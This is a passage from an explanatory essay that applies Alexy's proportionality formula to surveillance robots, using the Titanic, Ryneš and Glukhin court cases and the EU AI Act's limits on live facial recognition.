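Another objection is that values such as security and privacy have no common measure. Ríos Carrillo's *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* discusses arguments of this kind, which hold that some constitutional conflicts can't be balanced at all. Alexy replies with a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered such an order a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" was part of a running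 joke and harmed the officer moderately at most, so it could not justify damages. "Cripple" humiliated him, so that harm was serious too, and the court let the damages for that word stand.

Nobody can compare an insult with a sum of money directly. Alexy argues that judges instead compare how much each matters under the constitution, which gives them a common standpoint even when they disagree about the answer. This defence is fairly strong for a court but weaker for a family. The mother and her son have no constitution at home, and they may be quarrelling about whose standpoint counts.

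The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to weighing rights at all. In Alexy's account, Habermas thinks of rights as a "fire wall" that collapses once judges treat them as goals to weigh against other goals. Habermas also says there are no rational standards for the weighing, so judges follow habit or whim. Alexy answers that the court gave reasons in the *Titanic* case that anyone can examine and dispute. He also argues that weighing protects rights, because a serious interference always needs an equally serious justification.

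If the abstract weights are equal, weighing a serious and certain danger against a serious and certain intrusion gives a ratio of 1, which leaves the authorities free to install a camera in someone's bathroom. A person who would refuse that camera whatever the reason wouldn't accept this answer. Alexy says that violations of a person's dignity can hardly ever be justified, which still leaves room for exceptions. SURVEILLE's *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4* goes further and says that some methods intrude so deeply that the law must forbid them. A legislature can do both by banning a few practices outright and requiring proportionality for the rest.

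### Could a robot apply the test on the spot?

A robot in the corridor outside the mother's bedroom could put numbers into the formula. An attack would be serious, but the robot has heard only shouting, so the assumption that someone is in danger is just "not evidently false". This gives security a weight of 4 × 1/4 = 1. Knocking is a light interference with privacy, so the ratio is 1, a stalemate, and the robot may knock. Opening the door is at least a moderate interference, which makes the ratio 0.5 or less, and streaming video to a guard is a serious one, which makes it 0.25. If the robot then hears a cry for help, the danger becomes plausible and the ratio for opening the door rises to 1.

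These answers seem reasonable, but anyone who disagreed could change the inputs until the answers seemed right to them. The scale also has no value below 1/4, so a one-in-four chance of an attack and a one-in-two-thousand chance would get the same score. A robot that hears family quarrels every week ought to treat these two risks very differently.

A more basic problem is that the robot can compare only the actions available to it. The necessity step requires someone to consider every reasonable way of achieving the aim, including lockable sheds, better lighting and not using a robot. A patrol robot can't recommend against its own deployment, but the police can consider that option before they deploy it, and a court can ask them to explain if they didn't.

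The test also depends on reasons that other people can challenge. A judge who finds an interference moderate has to explain why, and the losing party can appeal. If the robot opens the door in two seconds, the mother has no chance to object before it comes in, and afterwards she needs someone to hold responsible. The test should therefore be applied mainly by the people who make, buy, deploy and regulate the robot. They can use the result to limit what the robot may do, so that it only has to choose the least intrusive permitted action that would work. A consequence engine like Winfield's could do part of that task.

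### A camera under the eaves

In October 2007, František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under the eaves of his house to protect his family, after unknown people had attacked them for years and broken their windows several times. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and stored the pictures on a hard disk that recorded over itself when full. It had no sound and no screen for watching live, and only Ryneš had access to it.

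The day after the camera went into use, someone attacked again overnight and broke a window with a catapult, according to the judgment in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*. The video helped to identify two suspects, and Ryneš gave it to the police. One suspect then questioned whether the camera was legal. The Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had recorded people in the street without telling them or getting their consent, and hadn't reported the system to the office. In its decision, the office fined him 1,500 koruna (Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů).

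EU data protection law exempts what a person does purely for personal or household purposes, and the Czech courts asked whether this covered Ryneš. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that it did not, because his camera filmed a public space, but it did not decide that the camera was illegal. The law also allowed people to process data without consent if they needed to for a legitimate interest. The national court could take into account Ryneš's interest in protecting his family's property, health and lives, according to the Court's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014).

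The steps of the proportionality test help to organise the questions left to the Czech courts. Ryneš had a legitimate aim, and his camera was clearly suitable, since it recorded the attack on its second day. Necessity is less obvious. A camera pointed only at his own wall would have filmed the window breaking but probably not the person with the catapult, so he had a good reason to include some of the street. It is harder to see why he needed to film his neighbours' front door, although a fixed camera can't always avoid what lies behind its target.

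Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, suggests that the judgment could reach beyond fixed cameras. A home robot films the street when it opens the door to a visitor. When it carries out the rubbish, it films passers-by and can't warn them all beforehand. The same approach still applies under the GDPR, which replaced the older directive (Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*).

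If the son's robot films a stranger on the pavement, the stranger has rights under data protection law, but the son may be able to rely on the household exemption if it films the mother's brother in the bedroom, even though the bedroom is far more private. The exemption protects only individuals, so it wouldn't cover the robot's manufacturer if the company kept the recording.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

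On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and obtained video from underground stations. They arrested him a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give the authorities the advance notice required of anyone demonstrating alone with a "quickly (de)assembled object". The judges decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up.

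In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that the police had used facial recognition to identify, locate and arrest Glukhin, and that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. Glukhin said the police had told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him, though the police reports mention only "operational-search activities". The Court found that processing his facial data met no "pressing social need", the phrase it uses to decide whether an interference is necessary in a democratic society. The excerpts in Police Human Rights Resources' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* stress that his protest was peaceful, blocked no traffic and damaged nothing.

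Better technology would not have changed the balance in this case. The police found the right man, so the measure was suitable and the claim that it worked was reliable. But enforcing a notification rule was of light importance, and the interference was serious. Alexy's formula gives (1 × 1) / (4 × 1), or 0.25, the same ratio as for the bicycle thief.

The Court required detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse of facial recognition, with even stronger safeguards for live use, but did not forbid the technology. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, therefore reads the judgment as calling the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. The United Nations report that the Court cites is stricter about protests. Under its recommendations, the authorities should use existing recordings to identify only those participants suspected of serious crimes. The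 NYPD's policy on the K5's footage contained no such limit.

The ruling also gave no one quick protection. It came almost four years after the arrest, and the Russian government had stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022. Moscow's network had meanwhile grown from about 175,000 cameras in 2020, all with live facial recognition, to more than 220,000 in 2022. The people who passed those cameras had no case of their own unless they learned that the police had searched for them.

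### Live face recognition under the EU AI Act

A legislature can do some of the balancing in advance. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with three narrow exceptions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* summarises them as very serious crimes, searches for victims and the prevention of serious threats such as terrorist attacks. Stealing bicycles from a car park is not one of the exceptions, so the robot that matched every face would be illegal in the EU without anyone calculating a ratio.

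Each country decides whether to allow the exceptions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, and can adopt stricter rules. The same patrol robot could therefore be lawful in one country and banned in another. Rights groups complain that the exceptions weaken the protection.

Even where a country allows an exception, the police need permission for each use. The text of the article, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* and Prighter reproduce, sets these conditions:

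- The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.
- They must consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be without the system, and the same for its effects on everyone's rights.
- They must complete an assessment of its impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database.
- A judge or an independent authority must authorise the use beforehand, and that decision is binding.

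In an emergency, the police can start before they complete the registration. The European Commission's *Recital 35* also allows them to start before they have the authorisation in urgent cases, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

The second condition closely resembles the balancing step. Seriousness corresponds to what Alexy calls intensity, and probability corresponds roughly to what he calls reliability. His formula has no separate term for the number of people affected, although it matters considerably whether a robot scans 20 faces or 20,000.

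Suppose the mother went missing one winter night and the police wanted patrol robots to look for her face. Her life would be at stake and the robots might plausibly find her, so security would score 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the robots scanned the whole city for weeks, the interference would be serious and the ratio 0.5. If they searched the streets near her home until morning and immediately deleted every face that wasn't hers, one could call the interference moderate, and the ratio would rise to 1. The Act requires limits on time, place and persons, and in a case like this those limits could determine whether a search is justified.

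The ban has gaps that matter for patrol robots. It covers only law enforcement, so it doesn't apply to a private company guarding a landlord's car park, though data protection law restricts the use of facial data there too. It also covers only live identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts live identification with systems that search earlier recordings. The Act classes those systems as high-risk, so the police may use them if they meet further duties, such as getting many searches authorised in advance or within 48 hours. A detective who ran a patrol robot's video through face recognition the next day would fall under these looser rules.

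Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for biometric systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. Until then, police who search recorded video still need a legal basis in national and data protection law and must meet the proportionality test.

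When the police do ask a judge for permission, they can describe the missing woman or suspected terrorist in detail. The judge must also consider the people whose faces the robot will scan on the way, but the Act gives them no right to be heard before the search begins.
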